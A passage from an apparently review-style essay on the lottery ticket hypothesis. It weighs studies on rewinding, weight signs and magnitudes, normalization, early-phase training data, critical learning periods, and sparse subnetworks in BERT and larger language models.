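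Paul and colleagues compared how the three methods change the sizes of the weights. Removing the smallest fifth leaves a gap near zero in the distribution of weights. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding fill that gap with new small weights, which the next round can remove without moving the network far. Fine-tuning leaves fewer small weights, so the next round has to remove larger ones. That increases R, and with it the number of dimensions the network needs.

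This is a reasonable explanation for why repeated pruning works poorly with fine-tuning, but the comparison is confounded. For fine-tuning, Paul and colleagues used a learning rate one hundredth of the original peak and also switched off weight decay, which could by itself leave fewer small weights.

New small weights also can't explain all of Renda and colleagues' results, because they help only if there is a later round of pruning. Fine-tuning lost more accuracy than either kind of rewinding even when the network was pruned in one step. A higher learning rate must therefore also help the pruned network recover, but Renda and colleagues didn't investigate how.

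The three methods also help separate the effect of the mask from the effect of rewinding. In an appendix, Paul and colleagues applied masks found by learning-rate rewinding to the early weights. The subnetworks trained to the same error as with learning-rate rewinding, so a mask can work at the rewind point even if the pruning rounds that produced it never returned there.

### Do tickets relearn an old solution?

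Evci and colleagues argue that a mask may guide an early network back to a region the full network has already found, so that the subnetwork repeats an old solution instead of finding its own. They base this partly on the finding that rewound subnetworks end up close to the pruned network that supplied their mask. They also compared the networks' predictions.

They used the gradually pruned LeNet-5 and ResNet-50 from their distance measurements. With each mask, they trained five rewound subnetworks ("lottery tickets") and five networks with random starting weights. They also produced separate pruned networks for comparison, each from its own random start.

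The table shows how often each kind of network disagreed with the pruned network that supplied the mask. It also shows the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from combining the answers of five networks. This gain is larger when the networks make different mistakes.

| Networks | Disagreement, LeNet-5 | Disagreement, ResNet-50 | Gain from combining, LeNet-5 | Gain from combining, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
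| Lottery tickets | 0.9% | 9.4% | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Same mask, random starting weights | 2.8% | 20.3% | 0.96 | 2.89 |
| Separately pruned networks | 2.0% | 16.2% | 0.77 | 2.15 |

Tickets resembled the pruned network much more than the other networks did, and combining tickets helped little. On LeNet-5, networks restarted from the pruned solution disagreed with the pruned network on 0.8% of images, and tickets were almost as close to it.

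ResNet-50 tickets return to the same region as the pruned network and make many of the same predictions. But they still disagreed with it on 9.4% of pictures, more than half the rate for separately pruned networks, so Evci and colleagues' description of the ticket's solution as almost identical to the pruned one is too strong for ResNet-50.

Paul and colleagues point out another limit of this experiment. It compares networks of equal sparsity, but the pruned networks aren't matching in the strict sense because they were less accurate than the full ones, by just over a percentage point for ResNet-50. Paul and colleagues' own experiments follow matching solutions from one sparsity to the next. The two studies still support the same general explanation, as does the experiment by Maene and colleagues in which pushing a network away from its earlier solutions left it without winning tickets.

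Another result in favour of lottery tickets is that tickets found on a large dataset can also work on a smaller one. Evci and colleagues apply their argument to this result too. If the mask and early weights lead back to a solution for the large dataset, the tickets may work because of ordinary transfer learning, in which a network trained on plenty of data does well on a related task.

The relearning account weakens the original explanation that tickets succeed because of lucky starting values. The full network trained from those same values to a solution, and the researcher then chose the mask to fit that solution, so it is less surprising that the starting values suit the mask. A successful ticket also does not show that its solution was present in the early weights, because the mask adds information from the end of training.

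A pruned network can also succeed without relearning the same solution. In Paul and colleagues' experiments, the first pruned version of ResNet-50 was as accurate as the full network but not linearly connected to it. Returning to the old region seems to matter only once the network is so sparse that it can't easily find another good one.

The early weights also matter. With the same mask but random weights, ResNet-50 ended in a different region and was less accurate. By the rewind point, training has changed the weights in a way that lets the subnetwork return to the old region.

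## Which properties of the early weights matter?

A rewound subnetwork depends on something the weights acquire in the first few hundred steps of training. Frankle and colleagues tried to identify it in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*. They recorded what changes during those steps, then altered one property of the weights at a time. Their main results come from ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per experiment.

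### The first 4,000 steps

The full network was tracked for 4,000 steps, or ten epochs. In the first ten steps, the gradients are very large, the weights move quickly away from their starting values, and many of them change sign. The gradients then shrink until about step 200 and grow again to a steady level by step 500. Accuracy and the average size of the weights both rise quickly over the first 500 steps, then more slowly. Test accuracy is 55% after the first epoch and nearly 80% by step 2,000.

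Earlier studies cited by Frankle and colleagues report that the curvature of the loss changes over a similar period. At initialization the Hessian has many large eigenvalues, positive and negative. Soon a few large eigenvalues stand out, most of the others are close to zero, and the negative ones are very small in magnitude. Training then moves the weights mainly along the few sharply curved directions. These changes vary with the architecture, and networks trained on ImageNet retain substantial negative curvature.

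All these changes happen together, so the record alone can't show which of them a pruned network needs.

### Altering the weights

Frankle and colleagues rewound pruned subnetworks to step 500 or step 2,000, altered the weights and trained the subnetworks to the end. They compared the resulting accuracy with that of the same subnetwork trained from unaltered weights and from the step-0 weights.

The size of each alteration was measured as the standard deviation of the differences between the new and old weights. The average difference was about zero, so the standard deviation measures how far a typical weight moved.

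One group of experiments combined the signs of the weights at one step with their magnitudes at another. If a weight is 0.1 at step 0 and −0.3 at step 500, the step-500 sign with the step-0 magnitude gives −0.1, and the step-0 sign with the step-500 magnitude gives 0.3. Another group shuffled the weights across the whole network, within each layer, or within each filter, which is a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image. The table shows the results at step 500.

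| Alteration at step 500 | Size | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs from step 0, magnitudes from step 500 | 0.033 | Between the step-0 and step-500 levels |
| Signs from step 500, magnitudes from step 0 | 0.042 | Step-0 level |
| Shuffled within filters, among weights of equal sign | 0.049 | Much better than an ordinary shuffle within filters |
| Magnitudes shuffled within layers, signs from step 0 | 0.087 | No better than random noise |
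| Shuffled within filters | 0.092 | Slightly above the step-0 level |
| Shuffled within layers | 0.143 | Step-0 level |
| Shuffled across the network | 0.144 | Step-0 level |

The step-500 magnitudes helped even without the step-500 signs, but the signs did not help without the magnitudes, whether the replacement magnitudes came from step 0 or a fresh random draw. Frankle and colleagues conclude that changes in magnitude over the first 500 steps matter substantially more than changes in sign.

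That conclusion is about the changes, and doesn't settle how much the signs themselves matter. Restoring the step-0 magnitudes affects nearly every weight, but restoring the step-0 signs affects only the weights that have changed sign since then. A weight that has recently crossed zero is likely to be small.

Combining the signs from step 2,000 with the magnitudes from step 0 worked about as well as the reverse combination, though neither worked as well as the unaltered step-2,000 weights. Only 9% of the signs change between steps 500 and 2,000, so Frankle and colleagues infer that these few changes are important. But each rewind point has its own pruning mask, so the experiments at those two steps differ in more than the signs.

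Shuffling the weights within a layer changes only their positions, yet accuracy fell to the step-0 level at both rewind points. Shuffling among the weights that enter or leave each neuron reduced accuracy just as much. Early training therefore does more than give each layer a better distribution of values, and the subnetwork must depend on how those values are arranged.

The signs of the weights account for part of that arrangement. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling weights within layers did slightly less damage at step 500, and much less at step 2,000, when they swapped only weights of the same sign.

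Researchers are unlikely to be able to skip the first 500 steps of training by drawing the step-500 weights from a simple random distribution. The shuffles show that drawing each weight independently would lose what the subnetwork needs. A more elaborate model of how the weights depend on one another might still work, but nobody in these studies built one.

### How much of the damage is noise?

Frankle and colleagues added unstructured Gaussian noise to the weights to test whether any sufficiently large change does the same harm, whatever its type. They scaled the noise in each layer to the standard deviation (σ) of that layer's initial weights.

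At step 500, subnetworks tolerated noise of between 0.5σ and 1σ before their accuracy fell to the step-0 level. At step 2,000, they were robust to 1σ and kept part of their advantage at 2σ. Kwok and colleagues later found that full networks also tolerate larger disturbances as training goes on.

Frankle and colleagues then plotted the size of every alteration against final accuracy, using subnetworks with 26.2% of their weights remaining. The correlation was −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000, so larger alterations generally reduced accuracy more. Size accounts for about half the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.45 and 0.53).

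This weakens some of the earlier comparisons. Shuffling weights within filters did less harm than shuffling them within layers, but it also moved the weights less, so we can't conclude that a weight's filter matters more than its position inside the filter.

The combinations of signs and magnitudes fit the pattern worst. They all moved the weights by roughly similar amounts, yet their accuracies differed considerably. Combining step-500 signs with step-0 magnitudes moved the weights by 0.042 and removed the whole benefit of early training. Shuffling weights of equal sign within filters moved them by 0.049 but did less damage. Some small changes are therefore especially harmful, and noise alone can't explain the results.

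Frankle and colleagues ran the same experiments on four other CIFAR-10 networks, the largest with 11.2 million weights, and describe the results as qualitatively similar except where noted.

### When the original signs were enough

The finding about signs surprised them because Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They studied winning tickets, rewound to step 0, in a small fully connected network for MNIST and three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They kept each pruning mask and replaced the surviving weights in three ways:

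- with fresh random values
- with the original values shuffled within each layer
- with a constant, equal to the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights, with a plus or minus sign

All three initializations trained worse than the original ticket when the signs were random, but they improved when every weight kept its original sign. With the original signs, even the constant, which gives every surviving weight in a layer the same magnitude, did about as well as the original weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training can easily adjust a weight's magnitude but has difficulty moving the weight across zero.

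They also found that some masks, which they called supermasks, raise accuracy well above chance when applied to an untrained network. An ordinary untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right. With a mask that favoured weights that ended training large and with their original sign, an untrained network reached 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. When they also replaced the weights with signed constants, accuracy rose to 86% and 41%.

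Supermasks work because pruning can have some of the same effect as training. Setting a weight to zero moves it in a useful direction if training was already shrinking it, and masks that keep large weights tend to remove such weights. When Zhou and colleagues froze the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero, the remaining network usually trained less well. They also used gradient descent to find better masks while leaving the weights untrained. With the best of these masks, their deepest convolutional network reached 76.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3% when they trained the weights. Choosing which random weights to keep can therefore work nearly as well as training them.

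Zhou and colleagues began with step-0 weights that already worked and asked which part of them was necessary. In ResNet-20, under the usual recipe, the step-0 weights don't work, so keeping their signs can't be enough. Frankle and colleagues instead asked which part of the change between step 0 and a later step makes the subnetwork trainable. Zhou and colleagues also used different networks, which were shallow, trained with Adam and made up only of convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers.

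### Signs from the end of training

Later studies used signs from much further into training. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, compared weight rewinding with learning-rate rewinding, which continues from the trained weights after each round of pruning. They took the mask and the signs from learning-rate rewinding but rewound the magnitudes in every round. These networks matched ordinary learning-rate rewinding for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

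However, the rewound magnitudes came from the full network after its learning-rate warmup, which lasted at least ten epochs, so they were not random. The experiment shows that the magnitudes learned after warmup are dispensable, but it doesn't show whether those learned during warmup are too.

Gadhikar and Burkholz use a network with a single neuron to show why a sparse network may be unable to correct a wrong sign. It has two weights, w and a:

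output = a × max(0, w × input)

The correct output is the input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network needs a positive w and a positive a. We assume that the two weights start with equal magnitudes and that training takes very small steps, so the magnitudes stay equal.

If w is positive and a is negative, training pushes a up towards zero, but it also shrinks w. Once both reach zero, the gradient is zero and training stops. If w is negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, for which the correct output is 0, so training again drives both weights to zero. Training therefore succeeds only when both weights start positive, and a neuron with random signs fails three times out of four.

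Extra inputs can rescue some of these cases by keeping the neuron active while *w* changes from negative to positive, after which pruning can remove those inputs. Learning-rate rewinding then keeps the corrected sign, but rewinding to the initial weights restores the wrong one. Since *a* still can't change sign, learning-rate rewinding fails half the time instead of three quarters. Real SGD takes larger steps and can jump across zero, so the proof illustrates how a wrong sign can trap a sparse network but doesn't extend to a ResNet.

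Wrong signs did less harm when the network had many more weights than it needed. Gadhikar and Burkholz removed 20% of the weights, then flipped a random 30% of the signs in each layer. With either kind of rewinding, the network recovered fully on CIFAR-10 but not on the harder CIFAR-100.

Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, used random magnitudes and tested when the useful signs appear. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three methods that remove weights during training (AC/DC, RiGL and STR) until 10% of the weights remained. They then trained new sparse networks using the final masks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

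| Starting weights, with the final mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparse training method | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Signs from epoch 10, random magnitudes | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.70 |
| Signs from epoch 30, random magnitudes | 74.89 | 73.70 | 73.91 |
| Final signs, random magnitudes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

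Signs from epoch 30 were enough to recover full accuracy, while the final magnitudes added at most half a point. Frankle and colleagues found the opposite at step 500 in ResNet-20. Signs from epoch 10 already recovered most of the accuracy, although the STR network was still about 2 points short.

Gadhikar and colleagues also tried to help sparse networks learn good signs by replacing each weight with the product of two trainable numbers, which makes it easier for the weight to change sign. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a randomly pruned ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights left from 71.56% to 72.19%. The gain is small, so making sign changes easier doesn't replace a period of training with more weights.

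### The role of normalization

*Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) offers an explanation for why copying signs fails in ResNet-20. Many networks contain normalization layers, which standardize the mean and spread of activations, then multiply them by a learned scale and add a learned shift. The scale starts at 1 and is nearly always positive after training, so its sign carries almost no information. The shift starts at 0, so giving it the trained sign leaves it at 0. Copying signs therefore transfers almost nothing that these layers have learned.

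Oh and colleagues took the mask and final weight signs from a network trained with learning-rate rewinding and gave the weights random magnitudes. When they also reset the normalization parameters, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about as low as with random signs. When they kept the trained normalization parameters, the new network did about as well as the original, was stable under SGD noise, and reached a solution linearly connected to the original's.

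They then changed the pruning procedure so that the signs would work without trained normalization parameters. During training, they repeatedly replaced these parameters with a random mixture of their current and initial values, so the network could not depend on the trained ones. On ImageNet, a randomly initialized ResNet-50 with the resulting mask and signs reached 74.65% with 27% of its weights, against 75.26% for the full network. With 14% of its weights it reached 73.65%, against 71.94% using signs from ordinary learning-rate rewinding. The paper's subtitle, *Sign is all we need to win the lottery*, is too strong, since the method also needs a mask from the same long pruning process and still loses 1.6 points with 14% of the weights.

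Oh and colleagues attribute the ResNet-20 result to resetting the normalization parameters. This is plausible, but their experiments don't settle it, because they took signs from the end of repeated pruning, while Frankle and colleagues took them from step 500 or 2,000. A direct test would repeat the ResNet-20 experiment but keep the step-500 normalization parameters. Resetting these parameters doesn't always cause failure, since signs from ordinary learning-rate rewinding worked without them in a VGG-11 on CIFAR-100.

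The table compares what each group kept when it tested signs.

| Study | Signs from | Magnitudes | Normalization parameters | Were the signs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Step 0 | Random, shuffled or constant | No such layers | Yes |
| Frankle and colleagues | Step 500 or 2,000 | Step 0; also random at step 500 | Reset, according to Oh and colleagues | No |
| Gadhikar and Burkholz | Learning-rate rewinding | After warmup | Rewound to after warmup | Yes, with these magnitudes |
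| Gadhikar and colleagues | Epoch 10, epoch 30 or the end | Random | Not specified in the main text | Yes, from epoch 30 |
| Oh and colleagues | Learning-rate rewinding | Random | Reset or kept | Usually only if kept |

Most of these results are compatible, because the experiments take signs from different points in training and keep different things besides the signs. The two results from 2025 are the hardest to reconcile. Both groups trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet starting from a trained mask, trained signs and random magnitudes. Gadhikar and colleagues recovered full accuracy. Oh and colleagues, who reset the normalization parameters, fell 2.6 points short with 14% of weights remaining. The two groups used different pruning methods and training recipes, and may have treated normalization differently, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

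### What the signs might carry

In some networks, most of the final weight signs are left over from the random initialization rather than learned from the data. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found that the signs in trained, unpruned image and language models are statistically close to coin flips. As they trained a small language model, the share of signs that differed from their initial values generally stayed well below half.

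Their explanation is that a weight must come close to zero to change sign, and that this seldom happens. Let h be the chance that a weight comes close to zero at all, and g an upper limit on the chance that it comes back after moving clear. If no single update is large enough to jump across the zone around zero, then:

chance of at least k sign changes ≤ h × gᵏ⁻¹

With h = 0.2 and g = 0.1 (invented values), at most 20% of weights would change sign at least once and at most 2% at least twice. A sign change here means moving from clearly positive to clearly negative or the reverse, so small wobbles around zero don't count.

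In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, by contrast, Gadhikar and colleagues found that about half the weights changed sign under all three pruning methods, as expected if the final signs were unrelated to the initial ones. Most of these changes came before warmup ended at epoch 10.

A network's signs, whether inherited or learned, help to pick out one particular solution. Two networks can classify pictures equally well with their neurons in different orders and hence with different signs. Copying the signs along with the mask steers a fresh network toward the version the mask belongs to. This would explain why Oh and colleagues' networks ended up linearly connected to the old solution. It also fits evidence from Evci and colleagues that successful tickets return to a solution the full network has already found. On this reading, signs can be essential for training a sparse network without encoding anything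 about the pictures.

### What a failed alteration shows

When shuffling the weights within layers greatly reduces a subnetwork's accuracy, the subnetwork must have depended on some aspect of their arrangement. But a shuffle changes several things at once, including which inputs a neuron combines, the balance of its positive and negative weights, how well each layer fits the next, and the match between the weights and the mask. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show which of these was essential.

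The need for rewinding also depends on the training recipe, since Maene and colleagues found winning tickets in ResNet-20 at step 0 by using very large batches.

An alteration that lowers accuracy also doesn't show what the weights represent. By step 500 some filters may have begun to detect edges, or the weights may only have reached a point from which a sparse network can train reliably. Shuffling the weights would lower accuracy in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the training data used in those early steps.

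## What data does a network need to reach a useful rewind point?

By step 500 of ordinary training, ResNet-20 has seen every CIFAR-10 training picture at least once, each with its correct label. To find out how much of that information a useful rewind point requires, Frankle and colleagues replaced those steps with training on poorer data. They trained the full network from random weights for a chosen number of epochs and used the result as the rewind point. They then used the original data both to find a mask with IMP and to train the subnetwork, and compared its accuracy with that of a subnetwork rewound to step 500.

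### Wrong labels, missing labels and blurred pictures

Frankle and colleagues tried four kinds of pretraining. Random-label pretraining keeps the pictures unchanged but assigns their labels at random. Rotation prediction turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle, without using the class labels. Blurring keeps the correct labels but shrinks each picture to a quarter of its width and height and enlarges it again, which destroys fine detail. The fourth kind combines rotation prediction with blurring.

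| Pretraining of the full ResNet-20 | Subnetworks compared with rewinding to step 500 |
|---|---|
| Random labels | No better than rewinding to step 0 after up to 10 epochs, and worse after longer |
| Rotation prediction | About as good after 40 epochs |
| Blurred pictures, correct labels | About as good after 40 epochs |
| Rotation prediction on blurred pictures | No clear benefit at any length tried |

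Training on random labels for ten epochs brought no benefit, even though that is about 4,000 steps, eight times as many as ordinary training needs to reach a useful rewind point. A few thousand updates are therefore not enough unless the data contain some pattern that the network can learn.

The pretraining also has to come before pruning. Frankle and colleagues pruned ResNet-20 first, then trained the sparse network on rotation prediction for 40 epochs before the main task. This gave no advantage over rewinding to step 0, and it lowered the accuracy of subnetworks that started from the step-500 weights. They conclude that pretraining works only with a suitable mask. That would fit the evidence that training with a mask returns the network to the solution the mask came from, since 40 epochs of rotation prediction could move the network away from it. A very sparse network may also be unable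 to learn rotation prediction well, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Does the early phase need information about the task?

Because rotation prediction worked, Frankle and colleagues infer that learning in the early phase "does not require task-specific information". They suggest that a suitably pretrained network may not need rewinding.

The result supports the narrower claim that the early weights don't need the class labels. Rotation prediction still uses the CIFAR-10 images, and a network that can tell an upright car from an upside-down one has probably learned something about the shapes of cars. IMP also uses the labels later, in every round, to find the mask.

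Training without labels was also slow. Rotation prediction took 40 epochs, a quarter of a normal 160-epoch run, to reach a rewind point as useful as the one ordinary training reaches in 1.25 epochs. Frankle and colleagues infer that labels speed up the early phase. Fine detail must speed it up too, since training on blurred images with correct labels also took 40 epochs. The network may not have learned the same things in the slower training, because two rewind points with different weights can give equally accurate subnetworks.

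The combination of rotation and blurring failed in ResNet-20 but produced trainable subnetworks in VGG-13, so the amount of information the early phase needs depends on the network. VGG-13 has about 35 times as many weights as ResNet-20 and a different design, and with only one network of each kind we can't tell which difference matters.

### How few pictures are enough?

Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, kept the correct labels but limited which images the network saw before the rewind point. With all the images available, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 needed 400 steps to reach a rewind point from which sparse subnetworks matched the full network. ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-56 on CINIC-10, a similar dataset with 180,000 training images, needed 800. Paul and colleagues then tried to reach such a point in half as many steps, using only part of the data.

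Small random samples worked as well as the full dataset over the same number of steps. The samples ranged from 4.1% of CIFAR-100 to 28.4% of CINIC-10, and the paper estimates that about 2% is the smallest sufficient share. For CIFAR-100, 4.1% is roughly 2,050 images, and the network saw each one about 25 times. But half the usual number of steps isn't enough to reach full accuracy at high sparsity, even with all the data. The comparison therefore shows that variety in the data matters little in the first few hundred steps, but not that a random 2% of the images gives a rewind point good enough for full accuracy.

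Easy pictures did reach that standard in half the steps. To rank the pictures, Paul and colleagues trained ten networks and measured how far their predictions were from the correct label:

difficulty = average over networks of ‖predicted probabilities − correct answer‖

A picture's score measures how far a network's prediction is from the correct answer, which is written as a list with a 1 for the right label and a 0 for every other. In an invented example with two labels, where the first is right, the correct answer is (1, 0). A prediction of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.14 away from it, and a prediction of (0.3, 0.7) is 0.99 away. Pretraining on the lowest-scoring pictures for 200 steps, or 400 for the two larger networks, worked as well as pretraining on all the data for twice as many steps.

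Pretraining on the hardest images worked less well than pretraining on a random sample, and on CIFAR-10 it was barely better than no pretraining. The same group had earlier found that hard images are crucial to a full network's final accuracy, so the images that help most seem to change during training.

Incorrect labels did harm here too. Paul and colleagues gave 10% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels during pretraining only. With 50% randomized, about 45% of the labels were wrong, and pretraining on all the pictures was no better than starting from random weights. Pretraining on only the easiest pictures solved the problem, because mislabelled pictures score as hard and so were left out.

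This is not a practical shortcut, however, because saving 200 to 400 steps of pretraining requires training ten scoring networks for 7,800 to 8,000 steps each, far beyond the rewind point. The choice of pictures also brings in information from later training, much as the pruning mask does.

### What easy pictures change

A good rewind point seems to depend on more than how many pictures the network can already classify, so classifying more pictures may not fully explain why easy ones help. Paul and colleagues compared the full network's test accuracy at the rewind point with the loss barrier between copies made there, and found that the barrier better predicted the final accuracy of the sparse subnetworks. Pretraining on easy pictures for half the usual steps also lowered the barriers on individual pictures about as much as the usual number of steps on all the data. Each point in that comparison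 is a single run.

A possible reason is that the gradients were larger on batches of easy pictures than on random batches. Paul and colleagues suspect that easy pictures push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up.

When ResNet-20 was trained with large batches and a high learning rate, learning-rate warmup on easy pictures gave worse results than warmup on random or hard ones. If easy pictures simply made a network more tolerant of large updates, they should have helped here too. Preparing a network for pruning is therefore not the same as preparing it for a high learning rate, even though warmup alone can make rewinding to step 0 work in some networks. Paul and colleagues point out that warmup takes up a much larger share of training, which could explain the difference.

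### When blurred pictures do lasting damage

Frankle and colleagues took their blurring method from *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). In that paper, Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained a convolutional network on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, then on clear ones for another 160 epochs. The network recovered if they removed the blur early, but if they kept it beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times as high as without the blur.

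They call this early window a critical period, after the stage of infancy in which an untreated cataract can permanently weaken an eye. To locate it more precisely, they blurred the pictures for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, and later blurring had little or no effect.

Other changes to the data were less harmful. The network recovered fully after training on upside-down pictures, and after training with labels consistently swapped, for example with every cat labelled a ship. A consistent swap still groups the right pictures together, unlike the random labels that ruined a rewind point. Replacing the pictures with noise did some damage, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but learns from blurred ones that pictures have no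 fine detail.

Changes inside the network fit that explanation. Filters in the first layer normally respond to fine detail, but after a long period of blur they responded only to smooth patterns, and later training on clear pictures didn't change this. Achille and colleagues also estimated how strongly each layer's weights affected the predictions. The middle layers normally have the most effect, but with blurred pictures the top layers did. The middle layers regained some of their influence if the blur ended early, but stayed underdeveloped if it ended at epoch 100.

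### Can the same blur help and harm?

After 40 epochs of training on blurred images, Frankle and colleagues had a rewind point as good as step 500, while Achille and colleagues were seeing the first lasting damage. Part of the explanation is that ordinary training produces a useful rewind point within one or two epochs, whereas blurring does harm only after dozens. Forty epochs is at the edge of the harmful range, so a network could have reached a useful rewind point by then without suffering much damage.

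The learning rate probably matters more. Frankle and colleagues used the pretrained weights as a new starting point and trained normally from there, so the rate went back to 0.1. Achille and colleagues lowered the rate by 3% after every epoch, so it had fallen to 30% of its initial value after 40 epochs and to 5% after 100. Their networks had to recover from the blur with much smaller steps.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested the effect of the learning rate directly. He reproduced the critical period in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using pixelated pictures instead of blurred ones. When he reset the learning rate to its initial value at the switch to clear pictures, the damage almost disappeared. The higher the rate after the reset, the better the network recovered.

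Achille and colleagues had argued that a falling learning rate couldn't be the cause of the critical period, because they also found one at a constant rate. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of their usual starting rate. Pawlak's networks also recovered poorly when he restarted them at 0.001, so the constant-rate experiment doesn't show whether larger steps would have repaired the damage.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Early training on blurred pictures can prepare a network for pruning, and the same network can later recover if training resumes at a high enough learning rate. But none of these groups measured both effects in one network, and they used different architectures.

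The learning rate may also explain why two studies disagree about small samples. Paul and colleagues found that about 2% of the data was enough for training before the rewind point. Pawlak later found that starting on 1,000 pictures, or 2% of CIFAR-10, reduced final accuracy more than any corruption he tried. His networks trained on the small sample for many epochs while the learning rate fell, whereas Paul and colleagues stopped using theirs after a few hundred steps. When Pawlak reset the learning rate, the whole gap in accuracy disappeared.

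### Can pretraining replace the early phase?

Language models normally undergo long pretraining on general text before they are trained on a particular task. If Frankle and colleagues are right that suitable pretraining makes rewinding unnecessary, a pruned language model should be able to start training on the task from its pretrained weights.

Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, tested this on BERT, which has 110 million weights. BERT had been trained for a million steps to fill in missing words, a task that needs no human labels. They fine-tuned it on ten language tasks and on the original missing-word task, removed 10% of the remaining weights in each round of IMP, and returned the rest to their pretrained values.

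They found winning tickets for every task, with 10% to 60% of the weights remaining. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the tasks.

| Task | Weights remaining | Full BERT | IMP mask, pretrained weights | Random mask, pretrained weights | IMP mask, random weights | IMP mask, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 30% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
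| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 10% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 60% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Working out pronouns (WNLI) | 10% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.3 |

WNLI is uninformative because every version scored about the same. On the other three tasks, both the mask and the pretrained weights clearly mattered. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed most of the benefit, as it had in ResNet-20.

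Rewinding BERT to a point between 5% and 50% of the way through fine-tuning didn't notably improve performance on the ten language tasks. So BERT starts fine-tuning already past the early stage that a ResNet must train through before it reaches a useful rewind point. The comparison favors BERT, because its million steps of pretraining are far longer than fine-tuning, which takes about 37,000 steps for MNLI. Chen and colleagues didn't rewind to earlier pretraining checkpoints, so their results can't show how much pretraining BERT needed.

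Masks found on the missing-word task also transferred well. With 30% of the weights remaining, they did at least as well on every other task as that task's own mask. Chen and colleagues call these subnetworks universal, but on some tasks even the task's own mask falls short of full BERT at that sparsity. When they instead kept, for each task, the fewest weights at which it had its own winning ticket, the missing-word mask matched full BERT on five of the ten language tasks and came within half a point on three more. Most masks found on an individual language task transferred poorly.

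The type of pruning matters too. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) also tested removing whole blocks of BERT, and even subnetworks made from the blocks that seemed less useful trained about as well as the others. Pretrained models of images and text also seem to contain tickets. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models kept 99% of their accuracy with 30% to 50% of their weights.

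### Larger language models

Recent studies of larger models also look for small subnetworks, but they keep nearly all the pretrained weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model by rewarding good answers changed only a small share of its weights, and that training only those weights almost reproduced the fully fine-tuned model.

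*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trained only a random 1% of the weights in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The choice of weights hardly seems to matter there, since nearly all of the 20 random choices did at least as well as training every weight, although any two had almost no weights in common. Random masks did badly in Chen and colleagues' BERT experiments, but those masks removed the unselected weights, whereas *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* kept them at their pretrained values.

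Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, trained only the choice of which weights to delete and left the rest unchanged. When training with rewards, they deleted fewer than 0.05% of the weights. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. A model with 1 billion weights reached 54.4%, compared with 60.5% for fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues' supermasks worked similarly on random weights, but Lu, Yang and colleagues needed to delete far fewer weights because theirs were pretrained.

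These studies show that a pretrained language model can learn a new task with very few changes. They don't test whether a small part of the model could learn the task alone. To test that, researchers would have to remove most of a large model's weights and fine-tune the rest from their pretrained values, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT.

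## Do linearly connected networks compute the same thing?

The error barrier between two copies of a network compares only their error rates, and two networks with the same error rate can get different pictures wrong. A vanishing barrier therefore doesn't show that the copies compute the same thing, although researchers usually take it as a sign that both have reached the same outcome. Networks that give identical answers to every input can also have a high barrier between them because their neurons are ordered differently.

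### Same error rate, different mistakes

In an appendix to their paper on linear mode connectivity, Frankle and colleagues ran the two-copy test on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and counted the images that the two trained copies labelled differently.

In unpruned networks, the number of pictures that two copies classified differently was about the same wherever in training the copies were made, though it declined gradually for the latest copies of ResNet-20 trained at a low learning rate or with warmup. Linearly connected copies of the standard ResNet-20, made at step 2,000, differed about as often as the disconnected copies made at step 0. Comparing the copies' losses on each picture gave much the same result.

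Pruned networks, by contrast, made more similar predictions when they were stable. Two copies of a ResNet-20 subnetwork rewound to step 0 gave different labels to about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. When the rewind point was late enough for the subnetwork to be stable, that number fell to about 350.

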